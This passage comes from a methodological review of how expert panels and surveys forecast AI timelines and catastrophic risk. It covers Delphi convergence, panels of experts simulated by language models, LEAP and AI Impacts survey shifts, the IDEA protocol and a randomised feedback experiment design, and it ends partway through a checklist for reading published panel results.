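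Barrett and colleagues, in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks due to AI Misuse*, extended the approach to ten quantities in a model of ransomware attacks, including the number of attackers and the size of the ransom. Nine experts estimated how each quantity would change as AI models became more capable. All nine started from the same figures for attacks without AI, which probably created some agreement before anyone saw feedback. For example, their first-round median for the ransom with the weakest AI model was $550,000, the same as the starting figure on the worksheet.

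This is one of the few AI panels with published evidence of convergence. Lorenz and Fritz calculated an index of how much panelists' numbers differed, which fell by about a quarter between rounds, from 0.73 to 0.55. No control group answered twice without feedback, so panelists reconsidering on their own could account for part of the drop.

The experts mentioned the panel's average or other feedback in only 0.6% of their rationales from both rounds combined. Lorenz and Fritz conclude that the experts moved towards the average without writing it down. That is plausible, especially as the rationales were only 234 characters long on average. But panelists who changed their estimates because of a good argument might also have given the argument and left out the average. In either case, the lack of references to the group is poor evidence that the group had no influence.

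*Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) describes a European panel on AI policy that deliberately did not seek agreement. The organisers invited 203 experts in April 2024 and received 22 responses in the first round and 19 in the second. Only 12 people answered both rounds. The other seven in the second round were new, because the organisers wanted as many perspectives as possible.

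Ojanen and colleagues called their two-round study a Delphi, but they designed it to map disagreements without pushing panelists towards a group view. The second questionnaire referred to general findings from the first and asked mostly different questions about specific policies. Panelists did not see detailed results and could not revise their earlier answers, so nobody can measure convergence in this study.

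The panel still agreed that whether European AI regulation stays useful will depend more on enforcement than on its technical details. Repeated feedback on that question cannot have produced this agreement, so in one respect it is more informative than agreement at the end of a conventional Delphi. But only 11% of those invited answered the first questionnaire, and the organisers' summary of the first round could have influenced answers in the second. The organisers found no systematic difference between the returning experts and the newcomers, but with groups of 12 and seven, they could have detected only a very large one.

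### Panels of language models

Barrett and colleagues also used panels in which language models played the experts. Lorenz and Fritz developed this into a method called Scalable Delphi. In each panel, one model plays five experts with different backgrounds, such as a malware analyst, an AI security researcher and a compliance officer. Each simulated expert receives the same evidence and gives an estimate with a rationale. A model acting as mediator then summarises the estimates and main arguments without identifying who made them. The simulated experts answer again, and the panel's result is usually the mean or median of the final estimates.

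The main attraction of running a panel with a language model is that it saves time and money. Lorenz and Fritz note that a three-round Delphi with people typically takes three or four months. They used GPT-5.1 to repeat Barrett and colleagues' study in two rounds, which took about 11 minutes and cost $11.

To test accuracy, the researchers needed quantities with known values, so they used three benchmarks that measure how often AI agents succeed at cybersecurity tasks. They hid one agent's score at a time and had the panel estimate it from the other agents' scores. Panels running on GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, both released in 2025, had average errors of 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points, compared with 12.3 to 20 points for guessing the average of the other agents' scores.

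These are good results, but each panel answered only once. No simulated expert saw another's answer, so the test did not measure whether feedback makes such panels more accurate. Estimating a missing benchmark score from similar scores is also much easier than estimating the probability of a catastrophe that has never happened.

### Removing the evidence

Lorenz and Fritz then repeated the benchmark test with less information. In the most extreme version, they removed the names and descriptions of the agents and benchmarks and left only the scores. The table shows the correlation between the estimates and the true scores, where 1 is perfect. For BountyBench, which covers several types of task, it shows the average of the correlations within each type.

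| Benchmark | Scores only | Full information |
|---|---|---|
| BountyBench | 0.30 | 0.71 |
| Cybench | −0.22 | 0.97 |
| CyberGym | −0.40 | 0.92 |

Most of the improvement came from naming the agents, while describing the benchmarks made little difference. The rationales also changed: one simulated expert filled a gap in the sequence of numbers when it saw only scores, but compared the agent with stronger and weaker ones once it had the names.

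The negative correlations are expected when guesses are close to the average of the other agents' scores, so they do not mean that the models reasoned backwards. If three agents score 10, 20 and 60, the averages of the other two scores are 40, 35 and 15, so the guess is lowest for the agent with the highest score.

Memory does not seem to explain the good results. When the models had to recall agents' Cybench scores without seeing any other scores, their average errors were 18.9 and 13.4 points, compared with 4.5 and 4.9 in the main test. The estimates therefore depended on the evidence supplied. A panel must respond to evidence in order to learn, but here the evidence came from the organisers. Testing whether simulated experts can learn from one another takes at least two rounds.

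### What feedback did to the simulated experts

In Lorenz and Fritz's two-round repeat of the ransomware study, estimates from simulated experts running on the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points per task in the first round and by 0.5 in the second, after the mediator's summary. But estimates from the same simulated expert running on different models differed by 4.8 points in the first round and 4.4 in the second.

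Each panel saw feedback only from its own model, so the second round removed most of the disagreement within panels but left most of the disagreement between them. Someone who ran a single panel would see a gap of half a point and might conclude that the estimate was precise, even though the choice of model alone could move it by more than four points.

Five simulated experts therefore provide much less independent information than one would expect from their job titles. When Lorenz and Fritz replaced the specialists in Murray and colleagues' study with five identical superforecasters, the estimates changed by an average of only 3.0 points for GPT-5.1 and 1.9 for Opus 4.1. Adding more experts simulated by the same model would probably do little to correct its errors.

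The fall in the index of disagreement also varied, from about 60% for Opus 4.1 (0.49 to 0.19) to about 20% for GPT-5.1 (0.10 to 0.08), with the human experts at 25%. Unlike the humans, the models routinely cited the feedback. They cited it in about half of their rationales across both rounds, and so in nearly all of those from round two, because round one had no feedback to cite.

### How one panel lost the right answer

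The question about ransom size shows how convergence can affect a correct minority. The worksheet stated that 30% of victims paid, and that those who did paid an average of $550,000. Barrett and colleagues wanted estimates of the average payment among victims who paid, and the human experts estimated that. But four of the five simulated experts in each panel multiplied the two figures and started from $165,000, the average across all victims.

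For the weakest AI model, the five Opus 4.1 estimates in round one were $170,000, $170,000, $175,000, $180,000 and $575,000. Only the $575,000 estimate came from reading the question as intended. The mediator reported the lowest, average and highest figures and said that one expert was notably higher. That expert then cut its estimate to $275,000. Its reasoning trace, the working a model produces before its answer, included the line "I was an outlier on the high side for ransom."

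If the other four estimates stayed the same, this one revision would have reduced the standard deviation from about $161,000 to $41,000, a fall of three-quarters. It would also have lowered the mean from $254,000 to $194,000, further from the $550,000 that the worksheet supported. The panel would have converged strongly by the usual measures because it lost most of what its one correct member had contributed.

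The corresponding GPT-5.1 expert received similar feedback and kept its estimate. It explained, correctly, that the others had probably mixed the size of the ransom with the chance of payment. The difference may be due to what the other experts had written. At least one GPT-5.1 rationale included the multiplication, which made the misunderstanding visible. The Opus 4.1 rationales left it out, so the mediator could not pass it on. But the two panels also ran on different models, so this single case cannot show that better rationales made the difference.

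Lorenz and Fritz solved the problem by rewording the question to state its intended meaning explicitly. All ten first-round estimates for the weakest AI model then fell between $550,000 and $580,000, showing close agreement on the right interpretation before any feedback. When the question was ambiguous, feedback had pulled the Opus 4.1 panel towards the wrong interpretation.

The Opus 4.1 revision is better evidence that feedback can eliminate a correct answer than evidence of why people conform. The reasoning trace contains a reference to being an outlier and no new fact about ransoms, which is consistent with social pressure. But a person who suspected a mistake could reasonably make the same revision after seeing four lower answers. A reasoning trace also doesn't always show what caused a model's answer, and a model that has learned from human writing may reproduce the way people talk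 about being outliers without having any reason to fear standing out.

The risk is greatest when nobody can check the result. Khan and Prithula (2025), in *PSI-Delphi*, propose using panels of synthetic experts to set priorities when no data or objective truth exists, and they present consensus as a strength. If all the experts run on one model, Lorenz and Fritz's results suggest that they will agree easily and that their agreement will mean little. Lorenz and Fritz recommend judging uncertainty by the spread in the first round and by disagreement between models, rather than by the final spread.

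One advantage of simulated panels for studying convergence is that an organiser can restart the same panel from the same first-round answers and vary only the feedback. With human experts, this would require several similar panels, and few fields have enough specialists to fill them. The results would show how a particular model responds to each kind of feedback, but applying them to human experts would require evidence that people respond in the same way. The ransomware study gives little reason to expect this, since the degree of convergence differed more between the two models than between GPT-5.1 and the humans.

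## Surveys of AI timelines and takeoff without feedback

Panels on AI risk have rarely included a control group that answers twice without feedback, so it is hard to tell how much panelists would have changed their forecasts without it. Surveys partly fill this gap because their respondents answer alone and see no group answer. If respondents' forecasts still shift together over time, something other than panel feedback must be responsible.

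### How researchers' timelines moved between editions

The research group AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, with almost identical questions each time. One is about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning AI that can do every task, unaided, better and more cheaply than human workers. According to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), the aggregate forecast was a 50% chance of this by 2061 in the 2016 survey and by 2059 in the 2022 survey. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports a date of 2047, based on answers from 2,778 researchers in October 2023. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, from October 2025, describes the 2024 results as "coming soon".

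The forecast date barely moved in six years, then came forward by twelve years in just fourteen months. ChatGPT and GPT-4 were released in that period, and according to Field, ChatGPT's release significantly changed how experts saw AI progress. News of these releases is therefore the most likely cause, though AI Impacts also invited authors from six publication venues in 2023 instead of two, so a different mix of respondents may explain part of the change. If a panel had held one round before the releases and another after, it would probably have reported a similar shift, and its organisers might have attributed that shift to the feedback between rounds.

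Although the aggregate shifted, AI Impacts noted that individuals still disagreed a lot in 2023. News can evidently move the aggregate a long way while leaving a wide spread, so news alone is a poor explanation if a panel's spread falls sharply between two rounds a few weeks apart.

Small groups' forecasts can also shift for no clear reason. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) resurveyed, in 2019, some of the people who had answered the 2016 survey. Their aggregate forecast moved from 2062 to 2076, but the group was small and the change was not statistically significant. First-time respondents gave answers similar to those from 2016. The forecast of a similarly sized panel could therefore shift by 14 years through noise alone.

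Even these surveys involve some feedback. AI Impacts' invitations have linked to past editions, and the first edition became the 16th most discussed paper in the world in 2017. Some later respondents probably knew their colleagues' earlier answer, which may have helped keep the 2022 date close to the 2016 one. Knowing that answer can't explain why the 2023 respondents moved away from it.

### Two wordings of nearly the same question

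AI Impacts asks some respondents, chosen at random, about "full automation of labor" instead, the point when machines could do any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Because occupations consist of tasks, AI that can do every task could do every occupation, so full automation should be possible no later than high-level machine intelligence. Yet Grace and colleagues report that the 2023 respondents gave full automation a 50% chance only by 2116, which is 69 years after the date for high-level machine intelligence.

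This gap is much larger than the shift between editions. Respondents were randomly assigned to a question, so differences in who answered can't explain the gap, and neither can social influence. Since a question's wording can distort everyone's answers in the same way, two otherwise identical Delphi panels could converge on different dates, one near 2116 and the other near 2047, if they were asked different questions.

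Definitions cause similar trouble when analysts compare surveys. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a median date of about 2040–2050 for even odds of a machine that can do most human professions as well as a typical person. That is a decade or two earlier than the date from the 2016 survey, but *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the paper on that survey, deliberately set a higher bar, so the later date doesn't show that experts had become more cautious.

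The published dates also depend on how analysts process the answers. Respondents give only three pairs of years and probabilities, so analysts must fit a curve to each person's answers and then combine the curves. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both steps involve judgment. The method of combining answers matters most when people disagree. If three researchers reach a 50% probability in 2035, 2060 and 2150, the median date is 2060 but the mean is about 2082.

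### A monthly panel without discussion

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) comes closer to a control group for Delphi because it surveys the same people repeatedly. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts from computer science, economics, industry and policy, along with 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public, who answer five or six questions roughly every month. Panelists forecast alone and without deliberating, partly because debate did so little to settle disagreements in the persuasion tournament. However, the institute publishes the results of each wave, so panelists can read the group's medians before answering the next survey.

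LEAP also separates two things that a panel's spread can easily confuse. For many quantities, each panelist gives a range as well as a central estimate, which allows Murphy and colleagues to split the total variance:

total variance = average variance within each person's forecast + variance between people's forecasts

Across all such questions, experts' own uncertainty made up 49% of the total variance, and disagreement between them made up 51%. If feedback removed all the disagreement but left each expert's own uncertainty unchanged, the total variance would fall by 51% but the standard deviation by only 30%, since the square root of 0.49 is 0.7. An official who took this agreement to mean certainty would be ignoring the uncertainty each expert had expressed.

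In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute repeated a question from the previous summer about how important AI will be by 2040. The scale runs up to 10, with credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. The table gives the mean expected level among people who answered both times, as reported in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
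|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The gap between experts and superforecasters fell from 0.36 to 0.17 without any discussion between them. The share of experts who considered level 8 most likely rose from 38% to 53%. In a Delphi, organisers would probably have attributed both changes to feedback. Nine months of AI progress is a simpler explanation, although panelists could also have influenced one another through the published results. Individual forecasts moved in both directions, with 15% of participants raising theirs by more than a point and 11% lowering theirs by more than a point.

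Some LEAP questions require panelists to consider the group's opinion, even though the questionnaire never shows it to them. For example, the institute asked when more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists. The median expert gave this an 80% chance of happening before 2100 and, if it did, a 50% chance of happening by 2050, which together imply a chance of roughly 40% by 2050. Someone who expects AGI in 2035 should give a later date if they think their colleagues will be slow to accept it.

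### Forecasts of faster AI research

Takeoff is the speed at which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Many arguments for a fast takeoff assume that AI systems will do AI research and so speed up the development of their successors. In a pilot with the Forecasting Research Institute, METR (2025) asked eight experts in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters how likely such a speedup was.

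For the main question, participants estimated the chance that "effective compute" would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. Effective compute combines computing power with improvements in algorithms. If a new model uses twice the computing power, and its algorithms need half as much for the same performance, effective compute has grown fourfold.

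| Median estimate | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Threefold acceleration before 2029 | 20% | 8% |
| The same, if AI beats human researchers at month-long projects | 20.5% | 18% |
| Each of four extreme effects on society | Above 18% | Below 0.5% |

When both groups imagined the same evidence, the gap between them shrank from 12 percentage points to 2.5 without anyone having to be persuaded by an opponent. The proportional drop was even larger in log-odds. The superforecasters seem to have doubted that AI would manage such projects in time. A forecaster who gave both of their medians, 8% overall and 18% if AI managed the projects, could put the chance of AI managing them at no more than 44%, because 18% of anything higher would exceed 8%. The experts' estimate hardly changed, either because they already expected this evidence or because they thought it was uninformative.

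The same method did not close the gap on the effects, which included COVID-scale disasters and a halving or doubling of world energy use within a year. The two groups still disagreed when assuming a threefold or even tenfold acceleration. As in the adversarial collaboration, they disagreed more about what very capable AI would do than about whether it would arrive. However, only 18 people took part, and METR warns that their answers to several questions differed by several orders of magnitude, which makes some of the medians fragile.

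LEAP has since put conditional questions to a larger group. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave AI a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity by 2100 if progress to 2030 is slow, and a 10% chance if it is rapid. Two experts who agree on both figures could still give very different overall estimates because they disagree about how fast AI will progress.

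Interviews give a better idea of why people disagree about acceleration. In August and September 2025, Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 of the 182 researchers they had invited (*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, 2026). Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to it, while academics more often saw major obstacles. *When AI Builds AI*, by Toner, Beers and colleagues, describes a similar split over the growing use of AI inside AI companies. Some observers take it as a sign that full automation is coming, and others as an ordinary extension of existing software tools.

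### Why answers may be correlated before round one

Experts can influence one another, or depend on the same sources, long before an organiser sends out the first questionnaire. Benchmarks are one shared source. Several of the 25 interviewees cited METR's measure of how long a task AI agents can complete, only about five months after METR introduced it. LEAP panelists forecast the same measure in spring 2026. The starting point was 1.5 hours, and the median forecasts for the end of the year were 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. During the survey, METR added a model that had already reached 3 hours and 6 minutes. The three groups gave similar forecasts without conferring, probably because they were extrapolating from the same few data points.

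Organisers can introduce a common error through the background information they provide. Murphy and colleagues acknowledge that giving all panelists the same information makes their forecasts less independent. When LEAP asked what share of American work hours generative AI would assist, it showed every panelist a current figure of 2%. A later version of the source put the figure between 1.6% and 6.6%, with a midpoint of 4.1%, so anyone who reasoned upward from 2% may have started from about half the true value.

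Influential reports spread a few people's estimates to many readers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) repeats the METR pilot's medians of 20% and 8%. If the members of a later, larger panel have read it, their seemingly independent estimates may repeat the opinions of the 18 people in the pilot.

It is harder to establish how much experts defer to particular individuals. *Deference on AI timelines* (Clarke, 2023) reports an October 2022 survey of 91 users of the EA Forum and LessWrong, two online forums where people often discuss AI risk. Respondents named the people whose views on timelines they deferred to most, second-most and third-most. The most common answer was themselves, which is some evidence that they don't all copy a few leaders. But anyone could respond, and people who named themselves could also name two others. The line between deferring and thinking for oneself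 is also vague. Someone who reads a famous forecast and then works through the question may sincerely call the result their own, even if a different forecast would have led them to a different date.

Even moderate deference can matter. Suppose each of twenty panelists gives a well-known report 30% of the weight and their own independent judgment 70%, and the report's error is typically as large as each person's own. Any two panelists' errors then have a correlation of about 0.16, and the effective number of experts is about five. If they weigh the report and their own judgment equally, the effective number is about two.

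Workplaces may influence people more than famous individuals do. Field and colleagues' interviewees generally said their colleagues agreed with them. Researchers at the leading companies described managers who encouraged talk of self-improving AI, while a PhD student said that academics who raised it risked "being derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Such social pressure acts on people for years before a panel begins. The interviewees gave other reasons for the divide between companies and academia. Company researchers had seen rapid progress first-hand, which is information, and people who already believed in it were more likely to join the companies. Twenty-five interviews can't show how much each of these contributes.

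LEAP found much smaller differences between the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists, and these differences were rarely statistically significant. This agreement is much stronger evidence if the four groups reached it separately than if they followed the same news and benchmarks.

People can agree without a common source. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, respondents gave a median 5% chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control. The median was also 5% among those who had thought little or very little about the effects of smarter-than-human machines, so concerned specialists can't have produced the overall figure by themselves. But 5% is also a convenient figure for anyone who means "unlikely, though not negligible", so the match is weak evidence that both groups had found good reasons for it.

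Anonymity can do little about any of this. It would help a professor who privately expects an intelligence explosion and is embarrassed to say so, but not one who has never considered the possibility because nobody in the department takes it seriously. Anonymity can also hide common sources. In a meeting, people might notice that six colleagues from one laboratory were giving the same figure for the same reason, but in a Delphi they would see six answers in a histogram and could easily take them for separate judgments. Each panelist who then moves towards the median gives the laboratory's view still more weight.

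### When most forecasters err in the same direction

Most forecasters can underestimate AI progress even when they never confer. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, the median expert expected the best score on a hard programming benchmark to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025. Experts and superforecasters also underestimated AI progress in the persuasion tournament.

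Not all forecasts were too low. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* describes an earlier survey whose aggregate forecast for 2025 was about right on benchmarks, too low on revenue, and too high on how much the public would care about AI.

Forecasters can all make an error of this kind without being afraid to say anything extreme, because people who have never heard one another's views can still draw the same reasonable but mistaken conclusion from the same evidence. If a hundred forecasters separately extend a trend that points to a score of 40%, and a new training method then produces 90%, all of them will be too low even though none of them conformed.

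The superforecasters in the tournament underestimated AI progress by more than the experts did, but the reason is unclear. Their low forecasts could reflect a professional culture that rewards caution, or a habit of relying on past rates of change, which had worked well for them on other subjects.

The spread of LEAP's answers is some evidence against conformity as the main cause. On the programming benchmark, a quarter of superforecasters predicted at least 60% by 2030, nearly twice the median expert's figure. In 2025, LEAP asked how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize Problem in mathematics by 2040. A quarter of the experts answered above 81%, and another quarter answered below 30%. People who were mainly trying to fit in would probably have given more similar answers, although they could only have done so if they knew what the others thought.

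## Designing and reading an AI-risk elicitation

Organisers of a new AI-risk panel want its members to learn from one another without simply drifting towards the median. Researchers have written several procedures for this and tested one of them on questions whose answers later became known. These procedures can improve a panel's estimates, but to find out why panelists changed their minds, the organisers also have to build an experiment into the panel.

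### The IDEA protocol

IDEA, which stands for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate, is a modified Delphi method that grew out of the Australian government's requests for help with biosecurity decisions. Hemming, Burgman and colleagues describe how to run it in *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*. Experts investigate the questions alone and give private estimates. They then see everyone's estimates under code names and discuss them with a facilitator, who asks what could make the answer higher or lower. Finally, they each make a second private estimate, and the organisers average these.

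For a quantity such as a date, experts give the lowest plausible value, the highest, a best guess, and how sure they are that the truth lies in between. Asking for the extremes first keeps people from anchoring on their best guess, and letting them choose their own confidence level makes them less overconfident. The organisers then stretch or shrink each range to a common level, usually 80% or 90%:

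new lower limit = best guess − (best guess − lowest) × common level / stated confidence

The upper limit works the same way. If an expert gives a range of 2035 to 2080 for some AI milestone, with a best guess of 2050 and 60% confidence in that range, it rescales to an 80% range of 2030 to 2090. For the probability of a single event, experts give only lowest, highest and best estimates, because few people can say how confident they are in a probability.

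Two features of the protocol are directly relevant to convergence. The facilitator uses discussion to expose misreadings, share evidence and test arguments, not to reach agreement. The guide also advises organisers to hold back background data until after round one, so that experts don't all start from the same figure. LEAP's panelists may have started from the same figure when they saw an outdated estimate of AI use at work.

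An example in the guide shows why misreadings matter. A group estimated how many crown-of-thorns starfish divers would count per two-minute tow on part of the Great Barrier Reef. All but one expert said 0.5 or fewer, but the remaining answer was high enough to raise the group's mean to 10.16. After discussion, three people revised their estimates and the mean fell to 0.32, much closer to the true figure of 0.14. The median, however, was at most 0.5 from the start, so an organiser who used it would have gained very little from the second round.

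### Evidence on its accuracy

The starfish question came from a larger test. Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, asked 76 people about 14 future events on the reef, 13 of which they could later check. They randomly divided the participants into eight groups, and 58 completed both rounds.

Averaging individuals' estimates reduced error more than revising them did. In round one, the typical group's error score was about a quarter lower than the typical individual's. The second round lowered the groups' score by only about another eighth. When individuals changed a best guess, they typically got closer to the truth 67% of the time, but when a group's average changed, it improved only 52% of the time. The groups' 80% ranges contained the truth for 77% of questions after revision, up from 69%.

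The median participant changed only three of 13 best guesses, so there was little sign of conformity. But the study had no control group, and Hemming and colleagues acknowledge that people might have improved just from being asked again. Results from RAND's small control groups make that explanation less likely but don't rule it out.

In the reef study, neither years of experience nor self-rated expertise predicted accuracy, so organisers should recruit widely instead of looking for the most eminent specialists. The average of all 58 people's estimates was no better than that of a typical group of five to nine, as one would expect if their errors were correlated.

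The IDEA protocol has some support from other subjects. According to *Reimagining peer review as an expert elicitation process*, IDEA groups have accurately predicted which research findings would replicate, and *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020* mentions early studies in which the protocol did well against prediction markets. All these questions resolved within a few years at most, so they provide little evidence about the accuracy of the protocol's estimates for 2100.

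### Six decisions for any Delphi

Belton, MacDonald and colleagues (2019), in *Improving the practical application of the Delphi method in group-based judgment*, divide the organisers' work into six steps:

1. Set up the process, which includes choosing the panelists and the issues.
2. Choose the software or other means of delivery.
3. Write the questions and response scales.
4. Provide feedback between rounds, and decide how many rounds to run.
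5. Prevent drop-out and deal with any that occurs.
6. Analyse and present the results.

The six steps are meant to give organisers a process they can defend at every stage, but a panel could follow them all and still settle on a wrong answer. They are most useful for finding faults. In *A critical evaluation of 42, large-scale, science and technology foresight Delphi surveys* (2022), Belton used them to assess surveys with an average of about 2,000 participants. The surveys seldom asked people for their reasons, and there were problems in how organisers summarised the numbers, both between rounds and at the end. Belton suspects that some organisers cared more about showing wide participation.

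Belton, Wright and colleagues (2023) found no evidence that exchanging rationales overloaded or discouraged people in groups of up to 19. This counts against leaving out reasons to spare panelists the reading. It also counts against one explanation for the U-shaped effect of group size in the 2023 forecasting experiment, that medium-sized groups had too much to read.

### An experiment inside the panel

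Suppose the organisers want to know the probability that AI will kill more than 10% of humanity within some five-year period before 2100. Every expert answers alone and writes a rationale. The organisers then assign the experts at random to one of four groups before asking again:

| Group | What each expert sees before answering again |
|---|---|
| No feedback | Only the question |
| Numbers only | The median estimate of five randomly chosen peers |
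| Reasons only | The rationales of five randomly chosen peers, with figures removed |
| Both | Five peers' rationales and the median of five other peers |

Each expert sees the median estimate of a different random set of peers. By chance, two experts who both said 2% might see medians of 3% and 12%. Both medians are real, and the organisers explain where they come from, so the organisers can vary the feedback without inventing figures.

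Bolger and colleagues recommend studying individuals' revisions in this way because experiments on real groups have little statistical power. In a conventional panel, everyone sees the same median, so 200 experts in panels of 20 provide only ten independent tests of its effect. In this design, each expert provides a separate test because all the feedback comes from first-round answers, which nobody had yet influenced. The experiment stops after two rounds because feedback in a third would come from second-round answers, which the earlier feedback had already influenced.

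### What the regression measures

To analyse the numbers groups, the organisers convert all the probabilities to log-odds and fit this equation:

change in answer = a + b × (median shown − first answer) + c × first answer + error

The coefficient b measures how much seeing the median moves experts toward it. If b is 0, they ignore the median, and if it is 1, they adopt it. With b = 0.3 and no other reason to change, an expert who said 2% and saw a median of 10% would move to about 3.3%.

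The regression includes the c term because extreme answers tend to move toward the middle even without feedback. If the first answers have a variance of 4, an eighth of that variance is momentary error, and the medians shown have a variance of 1, then a regression without the c term would give b a value of about 0.1 even among people who had seen no feedback. With the term, the analysis compares experts who gave the same first answer but happened to see different medians.

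The group without feedback provides a check. The organisers draw five peers for each of these experts too, but don't show them the peers' median. When the organisers run the same regression on these unseen medians, b should be close to zero. If it isn't, something is wrong with the analysis.

The same approach works for rationales. The organisers calculate the median estimate of the five people whose rationales an expert read, a figure the expert never saw, and measure how far the expert moved towards it. A rationale usually reveals whether its author is worried, even with the figures removed, so this coefficient includes some influence from knowing which side people are on.

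We can't tell from b alone whether experts followed the number because they trusted their peers or because they disliked standing out. Comparing the groups helps, because if experts follow a number mainly as a stand-in for arguments they can't see, it should influence them less once they can read some arguments. A b of 0.4 with numbers only and 0.2 with numbers and rationales would support that explanation, although the rationales may also have distracted experts from the number.

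### How many experts it takes

The number of experts needed to detect a pull of size b, with an 80% chance of success at the usual 5% significance level, is roughly:

n = 7.85 × σ² / (b² × s²)

Here σ is the standard deviation of changes unrelated to the median shown, and s is the standard deviation of the medians shown, both among experts with the same first answer. Suppose the panel's median is 5% and the middle half of its answers runs from 1.3% to 17%, a standard deviation of about 2 in log-odds. Medians of five random peers would then have a standard deviation of about 1. Suppose σ is also 1, so an expert at 5% could easily move to 2% or 12% for unrelated reasons.

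| What the organisers want to detect | Experts needed, with one question each |
|---|---|
| A pull of 0.5 | 32 |
| A pull of 0.3 | 88 |
| A pull of 0.2 | 197 |
| A difference between pulls of 0.4 and 0.2 | 393 in each of two groups |

Showing the median of 15 peers instead of five would make the feedback more like that of a real panel, but the medians would vary less and the organisers would need nearly three times as many experts.

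It is therefore feasible to find out whether numbers move people, but much harder to find out why. The comparison in the last row requires 786 experts, almost three times as many as in the largest AI-risk panel so far. Asking more questions helps a lot. If each expert answers ten questions and sees a new random set of peers for each, 40 experts provide 400 answers. But people differ in how readily they move. If individual pulls have a standard deviation of 0.3, the comparison needs about 75 experts per group, or 300 in four equal groups. The result would describe the average pull across ten questions, which might differ from the pull on the question about catastrophe.

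### Supporting choices

Several of the ten questions, such as the best score on a benchmark or the length of task that AI agents can complete, should resolve within a year or two. Once the answers are known, the organisers can see whose estimates improved. They can also test whether experts can tell good feedback from bad, because some people will by chance have seen a median close to the truth and others a misleading one. If experts moved further towards the accurate medians than towards the misleading ones, that would be a sign of learning. Success on these questions wouldn't prove that the same experts revise their estimates of catastrophe wisely, since in the persuasion tournament short-range accuracy had almost no link to estimates of long-term risk.

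A few months later, the organisers should ask everyone again in private, without repeating the feedback, to see whether the effect of the median lasted. If b falls from 0.3 in round two to 0.1 in this survey, two-thirds of the effect has gone, although some of the drop could be due to forgetting. The organisers have to withhold the full results until after this survey, because publishing them would give everyone the same new feedback.

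Experts who receive both kinds of feedback should read the reasons first and enter a provisional estimate before they see the median. Otherwise they know which side the group favours before they weigh the arguments. The provisional estimate also lets the organisers measure the effect of the reasons separately. But people may feel committed to it and respond less to the median than they otherwise would.

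The organisers should fix the number of rounds in advance and set no target for consensus. If they stop as soon as the answers are close enough, they are more likely to stop after a round in which the spread happened to be small. *How Delphi studies in the health sciences find consensus* reviewed 287 studies and found that 23% stopped when they reached consensus. Only 36% clearly defined consensus beforehand, and 61% were unclear or silent about when they had defined it.

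The second-round form should be blank, since people are more likely to leave their estimates alone when the answers are pre-filled. Organisers should also not use reciprocal scoring on the catastrophe question here, because paying experts to predict the group would give them another reason to follow the median.

### What it costs

Recruitment is the largest obstacle. For the reef study, Hemming and colleagues invited 305 people, and 58 (19%) finished both rounds. At that rate, an organiser who needed 300 experts to finish would have to invite almost 1,600. There may not be that many people with relevant knowledge of AI risk, and inviting people without it would change whose opinions the panel represents.

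The experiment also makes the panel less useful to its own members. A quarter of them receive no feedback, so they can't learn from the others before their second answer. Others, by chance, see a misleading median. The organisers can make up for this by sharing everything at the end and inviting a last revision, but that adds another questionnaire to an already long process. An ordinary IDEA exercise takes two weeks to four months to prepare and two to six weeks to run.

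Anonymity is harder to protect in a small field because a specialist may recognise a colleague from a single paragraph, especially when reading only five rationales.

With 20 experts, the four-group comparison isn't worth attempting. If all 20 see the medians of random peers on ten questions, the organisers could still detect an average pull of about 0.3. They would learn whether the experts moved their estimates in response to the medians, but little about why. Several small panels could use the same questions and feedback and combine their data. Otherwise, a small panel should probably follow the IDEA protocol, whose developers recommend it for groups of 10 to 20, and add the later private survey.

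### A checklist for published results

Most readers will have to judge panels that included no experiment. Suppose a summary announces that experts' estimates of the risk of AI catastrophe converged strongly, with the standard deviation falling from 18.3 to 9.2 percentage points while the median stayed at 5%. A reader then finds the individual answers, in percent:

| Expert | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J | K |
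|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round one | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 8 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| Round two | left | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 8 | 10 | 20 | 30 | left |

Five checks reveal what happened on this invented panel.

| What to look for | Why it matters | On this panel |
|---|---|---|
| First-round answers | They are the only ones the panel's feedback can't have influenced | From 0.5% to 60% |
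| Individual changes | The same fall in spread can come from one person or from everyone | One of the nine who stayed moved, from 40% to 30% |
| Attrition | Dissenters may have left | The lowest and highest both left |
| Aggregate used | The mean and median can behave differently | The median stayed at 5%, but the mean fell from 14.0% to 9.2% |
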